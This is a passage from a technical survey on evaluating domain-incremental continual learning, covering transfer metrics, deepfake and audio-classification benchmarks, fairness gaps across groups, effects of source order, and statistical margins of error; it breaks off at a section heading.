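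Shi and Wang argue that forward transfer in domain-incremental learning is "typically random", because the methods never see future data and are not trained to improve it, so they leave it out of their full tables. But they report it for the 11 sessions of CORe50, and those results are not random. Forward transfer ranged from 14.8 to 31.2 points, with a standard deviation of about one point or less over three runs. Naive fine-tuning and three methods without stored images scored about 15 points, while methods that stored 500 old images scored between 19 and 31. Models that remembered more of the earlier sessions usually recognised the objects in the next session better.

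The objection fits deepfakes much better. Fontana and colleagues trained detectors on six collections in order of release: DeepfakeTIMIT (2018), WildDeepfake and DFFD (2020), FakeAVCelebv2 (2021), COCOFake (2023) and CIFAKE (2024). Their simulation ran for 80 months, with 10, 20 or 50 batches of 16 images a month. It drew each batch from the collections already released and made each collection half as likely as the next newer one, so at least half of the training data came from the newest. At each evaluation, they calculated

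FWT-AUC(t) = the mean AUC of the current detector on all collections not yet released at time t.

Unlike ordinary forward transfer, this measure covers every future source instead of only the next one. It also doesn't subtract a baseline, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Across four networks, eight training strategies and three data volumes, the mean FWT-AUC ranged from 0.469 to 0.573. Better memory of past data did little to raise it. The detector that did best on past data, a small vision transformer trained with the replay method CLS-ER, had a final AUC of 0.932 but an FWT-AUC of 0.528. With naive fine-tuning, the same network had a final AUC of 0.777 and an FWT-AUC of 0.512.

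Fontana and colleagues then looked at the next collection alone. The highest AUC among 618 combinations of strategy and settings was 0.594. Among detectors that did well on known data, the AUC's margin above 0.5 shrank on average to 54% of its size from one future collection to the following one. Fontana and colleagues therefore estimate that the best strategy would fall to 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54³ = 0.515 after three more steps. The 54% average is fragile because each ratio divides one small margin by another that may be close to zero.

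They conclude that each generator leaves its own signature and that no detector can generalise to future generators without further training. The data support only a weaker claim, that detectors transfer poorly between these six collections. COCOFake and CIFAKE both contain images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet no detector scored above 0.594 on the next collection at any step, including the step between these two. A new generator can't explain the failure at that step. The collections also differ in their real images and in what they show. COCOFake has everyday scenes and CIFAKE has tiny pictures of single objects, while the earlier collections mostly show faces.

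Averaging can also hide large differences between sources. A detector with an AUC of 0.7 on one future source and 0.3 on another has an FWT-AUC of 0.5, but its performance is not at chance level on either. An evaluator should therefore report the AUC on each future source separately.

Other deepfake results suggest that methods do differ on unfamiliar data. The 2026 paper *Face-D²CL* presents a detector of the same name that combines three kinds of image features. After training on a sequence of sources, the detector had an AUC 6.6 points higher than that of an earlier method, SAIDO, on two unseen collections. On a third, WildDeepfake, its AUC was 10.7 points higher, so at least one of the two detectors was more than five points away from guessing. But WildDeepfake came out in 2020, and a detector that does well on it may still fail on future fakes.

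## Reading the average against its parts and the weakest source

Learning accuracy and backward transfer together determine the final per-source average exactly. A source's final accuracy is its accuracy right after training plus any later change:

R(T,j) = R(j,j) + [R(T,j) − R(j,j)].

The mean of the first term over all T sources is learning accuracy. The second term is zero for the last source, so its sum is (T−1) times backward transfer. Dividing by T gives

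A = LA + ((T−1)/T) · BWT.

For method P in the running example, this is 89.3 − (2/3) × 17 = 89.3 − 11.3 = 78.0. For method S, it is 78.7 − (2/3) × 1 = 78.7 − 0.7 = 78.0.

Learning and retention therefore offset each other in the average at a fixed rate. Missing a point of accuracy on one source lowers the average by 1/T of a point, whether the model never learned it or learned it and then lost it. With three sources, a method can have one point less learning accuracy and 1.5 points more backward transfer and keep the same average. With 30 sources, the rate is almost one to one. Two methods with opposite weaknesses can then get the same score, as P and S do.

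The joint reference averages 90.3, and both methods end 12.3 points below it. That gap is the sum of intransigence and the loss to forgetting. P loses 1.0 point to intransigence and 11.3 to forgetting, while S loses 11.7 and 0.7, which add to 12.4 because of rounding.

The derivation uses only subtraction, so it also works for AUC or any other score recorded per source, and for any fixed source weights. If camera A supplies 70% of a factory's images, B 20% and C 10%, P's weighted accuracy is 89.6 when each source is measured right after training on it. Forgetting lowers this by 18.8 points to 70.8. S loses only 1.4 points, from 85.0 to 83.6.

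The identity does not hold for the forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues, which is the drop from the best earlier accuracy. Their example source has accuracies of 70%, 80%, 60% and 50%, so its forgetting is 30 points. Subtracting that from the first accuracy gives 40%, but the final accuracy is 50%. The mismatch arises because forgetting includes the fall from the 80% peak, while learning accuracy does not include the rise to it. The identity holds only if each source's best earlier accuracy is the one measured right after its own stage.

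Readers can use the identity to check published tables. Vahedifar and Zhang (2025), in *No Forgetting Learning*, report average accuracy and backward transfer for methods trained on ImageNet in 50 groups of classes. For SI, which penalises changes to important weights, they report an average accuracy of 24.6% and a backward transfer of −78.9 points in the task-incremental setting. Learning accuracy would then be 24.6 + 0.98 × 78.9 = 101.9%, which is above the maximum of 100%, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Averaging over ten runs cannot explain the error, because the identity also holds for means over runs.

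### A contest ranked by the average

The 2026 DCASE contest in sound classification ranked entrants by the final per-source average. Entrants had to recognise ten sounds, such as barking, footsteps and a piano. Teams received 139 minutes of audio from the second source and 275 minutes from the third, but none from the first, which the supplied network had already learned. The rules banned outside data and pre-trained models, and the test recordings were not labelled by source. According to Casciotti and colleagues, 21 teams submitted 59 systems, and 20 of the teams beat the organisers' baseline.

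The table shows results, in per cent, for some of the teams' best entries. The last column gives each team's rank among all 21 teams by accuracy on its worst source, calculated from DCASE's published results.

| Official rank | Average | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Rank by worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6 | 87.1 | 81.5 | 70.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 78.0 | 91.7 | 79.7 | 62.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 82.6 | 62.5 | 3 |
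| 5 | 72.8 | 89.2 | 76.3 | 52.9 | 13 |
| 12 | 68.9 | 87.1 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 7 |
| 13 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 60.3 | 5 |
| 14 | 66.7 | 72.7 | 82.0 | 45.3 | 19 |
| 20 | 61.6 | 72.8 | 60.2 | 51.7 | 14 |
| Baseline | 60.3 | 89.2 | 49.7 | 42.2 | – |
| 21 | 59.7 | 77.6 | 41.1 | 60.2 | 20 |

Casciotti and colleagues report 78.8 for the runner-up, but its three accuracies average 78.0. The winning team had another entry that scored 78.8, which may be where the figure came from.

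The average does not show how well each system did on individual sources. The baseline came second from last overall but had the fourth-highest accuracy on the first source, and the team in last place had the sixth-highest accuracy on the third.

The fifth and thirteenth teams nearly swap places when teams are ranked by their worst source. The fifth team did 15 points better than the thirteenth on the first source and 7 points worse on the third. Equal weights put it 4 points ahead, but a user whose recordings all came from the third source would prefer the thirteenth team's system. Some of the smaller moves in the ranking may be due to chance, because the confidence intervals of Casciotti and colleagues separate only a few teams from the team ranked just below.

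### Worst-source accuracy

Worst-source accuracy is the lowest entry in the last row of the accuracy matrix:

W = minⱼ R(T,j).

In the running example, accuracy on the weakest source is 66 for method P, on source A, and 72 for method S, on source C. This is also the accuracy under the least favourable mix of sources, because no weighted mean can be lower than its smallest term. It is useful when the evaluator doesn't know the future mix or when someone might choose the mix deliberately. Das and colleagues point out, for example, that a fraudster could go back to an old deepfake generator that the detector has forgotten.

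The main drawback of ranking by the worst source is that it may only show which source is hardest. In the DCASE contest, 19 of the 21 teams had their lowest accuracy on the third source, so ranking by the worst source is nearly the same as ranking by the third source alone, and progress on the other two hardly affects the result.

An evaluator with a joint reference can instead use the largest shortfall from that reference. In the running example, the largest shortfall is 25 points for P, on A, and 19 points for S, on C. If the joint model had reached only 75 on C, S would be 3 points short there, and its largest shortfall would be 15 points, on B. DCASE published no joint reference, so nobody can make this correction for the contest.

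The minimum also tends to be too low when the test sets are small, because the measurements are noisy. If a model has the same true accuracy on every source and each measurement has a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of three results is on average 0.8 points too low, and the lowest of 30 about two points. Worst-source accuracies are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of sources.

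### What uneven scores can mean

Casciotti and colleagues observe that the top five teams had more stable accuracy across the sources, while lower-ranked teams had large gaps. They interpret the gaps as a sign of too much retention or too much plasticity.

A team's rank was only loosely related to how steady it was across sources. The difference between a team's best and worst source averaged 25.6 points for the top five, 26.3 for the next eight and 36.5 for the last eight. The top five were about as steady as the next eight, and the thirteenth team had the smallest difference, 13.6 points.

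The explanation is also hard to test from final accuracies alone. A low score on the second source could come from forgetting, poor learning or the difficulty of the source. Forgetting cannot explain low scores on the third source, because the models were trained on it last. Accuracies on the third source range from 40.8% to 70.3%, while three teams scored above 81% on the second, which suggests that the third is harder. But difficulty alone does not explain the low scores, because the teams' results on the same source differ so much.

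Some teams published accuracies from each stage in their technical reports. They measured these on the development data, which cover only the second and third sources.

- Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Audio Classification System*, describe the system that came fourth.
- Pi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Agnostic Incremental Audio Classification with Complementary Incremental Learning Systems*, describe four systems, of which System 3 came thirteenth.
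- Heo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Expert Aggregation for Domain-Agnostic Incremental Audio Classification*, describe the system that came fourteenth.

| System | Source 2, after stage 2 | Source 2, after stage 3 | Source 3, after stage 3 | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 58.6 | 59.0 | 46.1 | 52.5 |
| Chang and colleagues | 84.9 | 85.7 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| Pi and colleagues, System 3 | 82.5 | 73.2 | 65.9 | 69.6 |
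| Pi and colleagues, System 4 | 74.5 | 75.3 | 65.1 | 70.2 |
| Heo and colleagues | 77.0 | 76.1 | 50.4 | 63.2 |

Systems 3 and 4 are real examples of methods P and S. Over these two sources, System 3 had a learning accuracy of 74.2 and a backward transfer of −9.3, so its average is 74.2 − 9.3/2 ≈ 69.6. System 4 had a learning accuracy of 69.8 and a backward transfer of +0.8, so its average is 70.2. The averages differ by 0.6 points, but System 3 needs to forget less and System 4 needs to learn more.

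The order of the two systems reversed on the contest's test data, where System 3 averaged 68.8% and System 4 averaged 66.9%. Pi and colleagues had chosen System 4's final decision rules using the labels of the same development clips they evaluated it on, which probably inflated its development score.

System 3 probably did not forget the second source in the usual sense. To train it on the third source, Pi and colleagues froze the main network and the adapters for the second source and trained only new adapters and a new final layer, so the weights that handled the second source never changed. However, the system could now send a clip from the second source to the layers for the third. The resulting errors count as forgetting in backward transfer, but protecting the old weights better would not prevent them.

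The baseline has a similar problem. Chang and colleagues found that it sent only 16% of the clips from the third source to the layers trained for that source, because the layers for the first source were overconfident. In the organisers' own test, the baseline also did much better when told the source of each clip. Its scores of 89.2%, 49.7% and 42.2% are therefore not clear evidence of too much retention, even though they fit that pattern.

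Heo and colleagues' system scored 82.0% on the second source and 45.3% on the third in the contest. Such scores should indicate too much retention, but nothing restrained the system's learning of the third source. They trained all the weights of a separate copy of the starting network on that source for 120 passes, with no penalty for changing them. At test time, the system combined the outputs of this copy and of another trained on the second source. The low third-source score could come from poor training or from mixing in the wrong network's predictions. The accuracy of the third-source network on its own would distinguish the two, but Heo and colleagues do not report it.

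The third source could certainly be learned better. *Domain-Incremental Audio Classification Using Domain-Specific Experts and Prototype Classifier* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which reached 74.2% on that source in the development data. The system passes each recording through several networks, each frozen after its own stage, and a small classifier combines their features. When Park and colleagues removed two networks that they had trained from scratch on the second and third sources, accuracy fell from about 77% to 63.5%. The remaining networks were still frozen, so the two removed networks had helped by adding knowledge of the new sources, not by protecting old knowledge.

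A low score on the first source is just as ambiguous. The baseline scored 89.2% there, and three of the teams above scored much lower for different reasons:

- Chang and colleagues (80.3%) kept the layers for the first source unchanged, but their system could choose only between the second and third sources, so it never used them.
- Pi and colleagues (73.8%) also kept the original network unchanged in System 3, so its errors probably came from sending clips to the wrong network.
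- Heo and colleagues (72.7%) did not use the original network at test time, and further training had changed both of the copies that they did use. This is forgetting in the ordinary sense.

### What a single source's score hides

A model's accuracy on a source is an average over classes and over kinds of people or objects. The model can therefore fail badly on part of a source that looks safe in the accuracy matrix.

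In the deepfake sequence of Das and colleagues, the Palette test set has so many real faces that a detector could miss every Palette fake and still score about 96%. Those real faces come from the test sets of earlier sources, so a detector that classifies them correctly scores higher in more than one column of the matrix.

Differences between classes are also large in the sound contest. Chang and colleagues' system averaged 69.3% on the third source in development but only 37.8% on recordings of fire. Casciotti and colleagues found that the submitted systems, taken together, classified nearly 40% of the telephone recordings in the first source as alarms.

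The main aim of Das and colleagues, in their October 2026 study, was to find out whether such failures fall on particular groups of people. They compared eight training schemes on the 11 generators, with five runs of each. The training data had only "real" and "fake" labels, but the test images also had labels for gender, five age groups and ten skin tones. Das and colleagues scored unfairness in four ways, and on each of them 0 means that all groups fare the same:

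- **Demographic parity** is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of images labelled fake, whether or not the labels are right.
- **Equal opportunity** is how far the share of fakes caught in each group differs from the overall share, averaged over the groups.
- **Equalized odds** adds the same kind of difference for real images wrongly labelled fake.
- **Overall accuracy equality** is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups.

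The table shows scores on the first source's test set, in percentage points. The first row was measured right after training on that source, and the others after training on all 11 sources. DER++ and GradMatch are replay methods that store 3,000 images, and SOYO, PINA and S-Prompts learn separate prompts for each source.

| Training scheme | Accuracy gap, skin tone | Accuracy gap, age | Accuracy gap, gender | Equalized odds, skin tone |
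|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source only | 7.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 11.9 |
| Retraining on all data so far | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| SOYO | 54.7 | 13.7 | 1.2 | 23.1 |
| GradMatch | 23.1 | 22.1 | 3.3 | 24.9 |
| DER++ | 28.8 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 28.1 |
| PINA | 53.1 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 24.1 |
| S-Prompts | 28.6 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 21.3 |
| EWC | 45.7 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 38.8 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 41.4 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 44.5 |

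SOYO had the highest final average accuracy of the methods that did not keep all the data, but also the largest accuracy gap between skin tones, larger than that of naive fine-tuning. The gap of 54.7 points means that, in an average run, accuracy for the worst skin tone was at most 45%, which is below chance for a balanced test set. This problem is not visible in the accuracy matrix, where SOYO's accuracy on the first source stayed above 90%. If overall accuracy is above 90%, such a group can make up at most about 18% of the images, so it has little effect on the average.

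How well SOYO does depends on the measure. Its score for equalized odds was about half that of naive fine-tuning, because that measure averages over all ten skin tones, so a large failure on one tone counts for only a tenth of the score. The accuracy gap depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. This makes it more sensitive to a single failure, but also to chance in small groups, and it tends to be larger across ten skin tones than across two genders.

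The other measures can mislead too. The share of fakes in the test set differs between skin tones, so even a perfect detector would not score 0 for skin tone on demographic parity, and retraining on all the data scored 25.2 points. A detector that labelled every image fake would score 0 on the first three measures and have 83% accuracy on this test set. Like the forgetting measures, these can give a good score to a model that does equally badly on everything. This may be why naive fine-tuning, which lost more than 50 points on the first source, has a smaller accuracy gap between age groups than any of the six continual-learning methods.

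The amount of forgetting on a source did not predict how much fairness declined. With GradMatch, accuracy fell by about 6 points on the third source and about 20 on the fifth, but the accuracy gap between age groups grew more on the third. A shortage of training images for a group explains only part of the problem. Das and colleagues estimated that EWC protected the weights that matter for dark-skinned women, who made up about 12% of the training data, better than those that matter for women with medium skin tones, who made up about 34%.

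An evaluator who has group labels can add the lowest group accuracy for each source to the matrix, along with the number of test images in that group. Without group labels, the evaluator can still easily record the accuracy for each class.

### Ways to report the trade-off

The simplest way to show the trade-off is to report learning accuracy and backward transfer next to the average. Any two of the three determine the third, so reporting all three also lets readers check the arithmetic. Readers also need the number of sources, T, because the relation between the three depends on it.

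With many methods, a scatter plot is easier to read. Plotting backward transfer horizontally and learning accuracy vertically puts methods with the same average on a straight line with slope −(T−1)/T. P is at (−17, 89.3) and S at (−1, 78.7), both on the line for an average of 78.0. A method above and to the right of another learns better and forgets less. Between two methods on the same line, the choice depends on whether the user would find it easier to repair forgetting or poor learning. Drawing the lines keeps readers from judging methods by their distance to the top right corner, which would weight the two measures differently from the average.

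Other authors combine the parts into one score. The table compares the scores for P and S and lists the main assumption behind each.

| Score | Method P | Method S | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final per-source average | 78.0 | 78.0 | A point never learned costs as much as a point forgotten |
| Worst-source accuracy | 66 | 72 | Only the weakest source matters |
| Largest shortfall from the joint reference (lower is better) | 25 | 19 | The joint model shows what is possible on each source |
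| Worst-case accuracy, tested once per stage | 78.0 | 78.0 | Each earlier source counts at its lowest point |
| Performance-aware relative forgetting (lower is better) | 5.8% | 0.1% | Errors matter only on sources where accuracy has fallen |
| Plasticity–Stability score | 0.77 | 0.52 | Every source could reach 100%, and learning and keeping matter equally |

The last score comes from Vahedifar and Zhang. Its plasticity part is the share of the remaining error that training on a new source removes, averaged over all sources but the first:

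Plasticity = (1/(T−1)) Σₖ [R(k,k) − R(k−1,k)] / [1 − R(k−1,k)], for k = 2 to T,

with accuracies written as fractions. Its stability part is 1 minus the mean drop on earlier sources, with any gain counted as zero. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either part is low. A frozen model has a plasticity of zero and so scores zero, however well it does on the new sources. This prevents a method from winning by doing nothing.

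In the running example, P closed 70% of the remaining error on B and 74% on C, so its plasticity is 0.72. Its stability is 0.83. S has a plasticity of 0.35 and a stability of 0.99. P therefore clearly wins, although both methods end with the same average.

This large lead depends on the assumption that every source could reach 100%. With P's starting accuracies, a method that matched the joint reference on B and C and forgot nothing would score only 0.85. On a source where even the joint model reaches only 60%, every method's plasticity would look poor.

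The score can also rank a less accurate method first. Vahedifar and Zhang trained 13 methods on ImageNet in ten groups of classes, telling each model which group a test image came from. Their own method, NFL+, had the best Plasticity–Stability score (0.63) but only the fifth-highest final accuracy (51.4%). DyTox, which stores old images, had the highest accuracy (59.4%) but a score of 0.58. These figures come from the same table as the impossible result for SI, so they illustrate how the rankings can differ but are weak evidence of which method is better.

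The score also suits domain-incremental learning less well than the class- and task-incremental experiments in which Vahedifar and Zhang used it. In class-incremental learning, accuracy on a new group of classes is zero before training, so plasticity equals the accuracy right after training. When sources share their labels, a model that has already learned more from earlier sources gets a lower score for reaching the same accuracy. Plasticity is 0.2 when accuracy rises from 85% to 88%, and 0.8 when it rises from 40% to 88%.

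## Source order, repeated runs and the margin of error

An accuracy matrix comes from one order of the sources, a limited set of test items and often a single training run. Changing any of these changes the averages, so evaluators need to know by how much before they trust a small difference between two methods.

Source order matters partly because each later stage of training can overwrite what the model learned earlier, so the first source is the most exposed to forgetting and the last is not exposed at all. The first source can also shape how the model learns the others. Li and colleagues' method, DCE, trains its prompts on the first source and then freezes them, so the model represents data from every later source with features fitted to the first.

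The sizes of the sources matter too. In *Severity of Catastrophic Forgetting in Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Witte, Schuster and colleagues (2023) used naive fine-tuning to train a detector on street scenes by day, at night, and at dawn or dusk, in all six orders. They scored it by mean average precision, which measures how well the detector finds and labels objects. Joint training reached 0.304. The table shows four of the orders, with backward transfer as a percentage of the final score on the earlier sources.

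| Order | Final average | Relative backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Day, night, dawn | 0.228 | −15.0% |
| Day, dawn, night | 0.263 | −10.5% |
| Dawn, night, day | 0.264 | +11.5% |
| Night, dawn, day | 0.268 | +7.2% |

Two of these orders end within 0.001 of each other, but one shows clear forgetting and the other a clear gain. Day has the most images and dawn the fewest, so a detector that starts with dawn learns little at first and then improves on dawn scenes when it trains on the daytime images. Nothing in the training protected old knowledge, so the positive backward transfer comes from the small first source.

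### What simple models predict

Researchers have worked out exactly how source order affects linear models. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study a case close to domain-incremental learning. The inputs differ between sources, but one set of weights fits every source, as with a pedestrian detector that must work in several countries. The model has more weights than it needs, and training on a source moves them to the nearest values that fit that source perfectly.

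With two sources, each seen once, forgetting is at most ½cos²θ(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between the input directions that the sources use. This bound is zero at 0° and 90° and highest at 45°, so sources that partly overlap interfere most. Nearly identical sources require almost no change to the weights, and unrelated sources use separate directions. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) adds that this pattern disappears when the model has barely more weights than it needs.

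Forgetting can be much worse in longer sequences. Evron and colleagues construct one in which each source resembles the one before it, but the last has almost nothing in common with most of the others. The weights change a little with each source, and the model ends up forgetting nearly everything.

A random order prevents this on average, if the sequence is long enough. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves this for sources that appear only once. On a scale where total forgetting is 1, the expected forgetting after k sources is at most 7/(k−1)^¼. This bound falls below 1 only after about 2,400 sources, so it guarantees nothing for benchmarks with 4 to 30 sources. A second bound in the same theorem helps with those benchmarks only if each source uses nearly all the input directions.

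Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, assume instead that the inputs are alike but each source has its own best weights. Only one part of the expected final error then depends on the order:

(1/T) Σᵢ (1 − r) · r^(T−i) · Dᵢ.

Here Dᵢ is the sum of the squared distances between the best weights for source i and those for every other source. The constant r is 1 − n/p, for n training examples per source and p weights in the model. The last source counts most, and each earlier one counts r times as much as the next. The error is therefore lowest when the source least like the others comes first and the most typical one comes last. Suppose r = 0.5 and there are three sources, two of them identical and the third at distance 1 from both. This part of the error is 0.33 if the source that differs comes first and 0.46 if it comes last.

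The order with the lowest final error may not be the one with the least forgetting. Lin and colleagues find that when all the sources but one are identical, forgetting is lowest if the odd source comes between second place and the middle, but final error is lowest if it comes first.

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, reach the same rule with a different linear model, provided the sources are similar enough on average. They also find that neighbouring sources should be dissimilar. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) notes that Samuel Bell and Neil Lawrence had expected similar neighbours to work best, but according to Li and Hiratani, Bell and Lawrence's own image experiments showed the opposite. Li and Hiratani confirmed both rules on three image collections, but their tasks had different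 classes, so the rules may not carry over to sources that share their labels. The rules also require samples from every source in advance, so a developer can use them only when several sources are already available.

### Five orders on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues ran nine methods on Office-Home, DomainNet, CORe50 and CDDB-Hard, with five source orders on each. The table shows the average over stages on DomainNet, in per cent. S-iPrompt is a version of S-Prompts.

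| First source | SimpleCIL | S-iPrompt | DCE | DCE's lead over S-iPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 38.9 | 56.7 | 62.2 | 5.5 |
| Infographics | 34.2 | 48.5 | 55.0 | 6.5 |
| Paintings | 44.5 | 63.0 | 66.5 | 3.5 |
| Photographs | 51.0 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 4.4 |
| Sketches | 36.7 | 61.2 | 67.6 | 6.4 |

SimpleCIL, the frozen model, had a final accuracy of 40.6% in all five runs, because the class averages it stores do not depend on the order of the sources. But its average accuracy over stages ranged from 34.2% to 51.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. This average partly measures which sources came first, because it gives the first source the most weight and photographs are much easier than infographics.

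This makes it risky to compare averages over stages between papers that use different orders. SimpleCIL's 51.0% with photographs first is higher than the five-order means of L2P (48.5%) and CODA-Prompt (47.6%), two methods that train prompts. But with photographs first, both scored higher than SimpleCIL, at 58.7% and 57.2%.

Final accuracy varied much less across source orders on DomainNet than on CDDB-Hard. On DomainNet, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for S-iPrompt, 0.5 for DCE and 2.3 for L2P. On CDDB-Hard, MEMO's final accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 83.9%, and its two best results came from the two orders that start with GauGAN fakes. Li and colleagues' summary lists a standard deviation of only 1.7 points for MEMO on CDDB-Hard, but that row repeats MEMO's figures for CORe50. The standard deviation calculated from the five separate results is 13.5 points.

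Two other oddities in the separate results look like errors. DualPrompt's DomainNet scores for two of the orders are identical to iCaRL's. SimpleCIL uses a frozen model, so its final accuracy shouldn't depend on the order, but on CDDB-Hard it was 63.3% in four orders and 67.1% in the other. Something else must have changed in that run. A frozen model is therefore an easy way to check that every run used the same setup.

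The five orders were also less varied than one might expect. None of the DomainNet orders starts with Quickdraw, the collection of hasty doodles. On CORe50, the first two orders are one sequence started at different points, and the other three are a second sequence started at different points.

### Orders that favour one method

Training on Quickdraw first can greatly change the gap between two methods. Geng and colleagues tested six DomainNet orders, each with a different first source. Their own method, LAVA, finished 0.46 points ahead of PINA when photographs came first and 4.93 points ahead when Quickdraw came first. They attribute PINA's drop to its reliance on the first source. But they also shuffled the other five sources each time, so the drop may not come from Quickdraw's position alone. Comparing two orders that differ only in Quickdraw's position would settle this.

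An order that is hard for one model can be easy for another. Xiao and Vu (2025), in *What Affects the Performance of Fake Audio Detection?*, trained three detectors of synthetic speech on 19 sources in turn, each with fakes from a different speech generator. They used one random order and one that grouped the generators by the recordings used to build them. They compared four training methods, including replay and LwF.

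Replay generally had the lowest error in both orders. With LwF, the smallest detector did worse in the grouped order, while a mid-sized one did worse in the random order. The largest detector improved almost steadily with LwF while it trained on ten generators built from the same recordings. Xiao and Vu suggest that smooth transitions between sources help LwF because it makes the new model imitate the previous one. Two orders are too few to establish which kind of order is harder for each detector, but they show that the effect of order depends on both the method and the model.

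### Which orders to test

The best choice of orders depends on the claim. Ordering sources by release date suits a claim about how a deepfake detector would have performed over the years covered, but it gives only one sequence, so it can't show how a method would do if the next generators appeared in a different order.

Random orders suit benchmarks that have no natural sequence, where the claim is about the average across orders. But they may understate forgetting in a stream that changes gradually, because shuffling breaks up the kind of slow drift that causes the most forgetting in Evron and colleagues' model.

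A few random orders will often miss the bad ones. The chance that five random orders all avoid the worst tenth is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and it takes 29 orders to bring it below 5%. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed the problem in class-incremental learning by splitting six classes into three pairs and running all 90 orders. For one method, the easiest and hardest orders differed by up to 20 points, and a sample of three random orders greatly understated the spread. This is partly because the usual calculation they describe divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two, which makes the standard deviation about 28% too low on average when results are normally distributed.

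Lai and colleagues also argue that averaging over random orders is impractical, estimating that with 100 classes it would take about 20,000 orders to get the mean within ten points. That estimate is far too high because it grows with the number of possible orders, which does not affect how precisely a random sample estimates a mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives 185 orders for the same precision, and far fewer are enough when results vary by only a few points.

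They propose testing one easy order, one hard order and one random order, chosen by how similar the class names in neighbouring stages are. In domain-incremental learning all sources have the same class names, so an evaluator would have to compare image features instead. The hard order is useful for supporting claims about robustness, for example when an attacker may influence which data arrive next. Its result should be reported separately, because an average over all three orders reflects neither typical nor worst-case performance. The hardest order also differs between methods, so using the same hard order for all of them may put some at a disadvantage.

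On small benchmarks, an evaluator can run every source order instead of choosing a few. Office-Home has four sources and only 24 orders, so running them all gives the true mean and the true worst case. DomainNet has 720 orders, but six are enough to put every source in every position once and to have every source directly follow every other source once. This balances the weights in the average over stages, which five arbitrary orders do not.

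### The error from a limited test set

Even a single finished model has a margin of error, because its accuracy on a finite test set differs somewhat from its accuracy on all possible items from the same source. If the model's accuracy on source j is pⱼ, measured on nⱼ independent items, the variance of that measurement is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/nⱼ. The variances of separate test sets add up, so the standard error of the final per-source average is

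SE = (1/T) · √( Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/nⱼ ).

In the running example with 1,000 test items per source, method P's accuracies of 66, 78 and 90 average 78.0, with a standard error of 0.73 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or ±1.4 points. P's accuracy on source A, which is also its worst-source accuracy, has a margin of ±2.9 points.

When the sources are weighted equally, the smallest test set limits the precision of the average. If source C had only 100 items, the margin of error on P's average would rise to 2.4 points, and testing more items from A and B could not bring it below 2.0.

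The formula assumes independent items, but CORe50's 45,000 test images come from about 150 short videos. DCE's accuracy of 84.8% on CORe50 would have a margin of 0.3 points if every image were independent, and 5.7 points if the images in each video were either all classified correctly or all classified incorrectly. The true margin lies between the two, and could be estimated by resampling whole videos instead of single images.

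### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

A larger test set does not reduce the variation between training runs. Two runs with the same data and source order can give different results if they use different seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting weights or the shuffling of batches. Changing the source order adds further variation. If an evaluator runs each order only once, the standard deviation across orders includes both kinds of variation.

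Running several seeds for each order separates the variation due to order from the variation due to seed. Suppose an evaluator trains a method on five orders with three seeds each. The standard deviation is 1.0 point between seeds of the same order and 2.3 points between the five order means. Seeds contribute 1.0²/3 to the variance of the order means, so order accounts for a standard deviation of √(2.3² − 1.0²/3), or about 2.2 points. The margin of error on the overall mean is about 2.9 points. If the goal is only a precise mean, it would be better to use the 15 runs on 15 different orders, which would reduce the margin to about 1.4 points.

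When two methods run on the same orders, the evaluator should calculate the difference for each order and then the margin of error of those differences, because much of the variation between orders affects both methods alike and cancels out. On DomainNet, DCE's lead over S-iPrompt in the average over stages was 5.5, 6.5, 3.5, 4.4 and 6.4 points on the five orders. The mean lead is 5.3 points with a margin of 1.6, so DCE is clearly ahead on orders like these. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give a margin of 9.3 points, too wide to rule out chance.

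A similar average lead can be much less certain. DCE's final accuracy on CDDB-Hard was 5.9 points higher than MEMO's on average, but the differences for the five source orders were 8.0, 0.4, 12.9, −7.8 and 15.8 points, which gives a margin of error of 11.9 points. The difference depends heavily on the order, so five orders are too few to tell which method is better on average.

The same idea works for test items when two methods classify the same ones. In the running example, the margin on the difference between the averages of P and S would be 2.1 points if their errors were unrelated. But many items are easy or hard for both methods, which reduces the margin. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 26% of the items from A, 12% from B and 22% from C, the margin is 1.5 points.

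In the DCASE sound contest, Casciotti and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for every system. Only the first- and fourth-placed teams scored outside the interval of the team ranked just below. Even these two cases are doubtful, because the winner's lead of 0.8 points in the published averages counts as significant while the third-placed team's lead of 1.8 does not. All the teams classified the same recordings, so comparing neighbouring teams clip by clip would be a more sensitive test than checking one team's score against another's interval.

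## Setting the conditions under which methods are compared

Even if a method leads across source orders and random seeds, its lead can depend on choices shared by all the runs. Researchers decide how to tune each method, how much of the network it may change, what information the model gets about a test item, how much data and computation each method may use, and which network training starts from. Each of these choices can change which method comes first, as can the weights in an average or the order of the sources.

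### Choosing the settings

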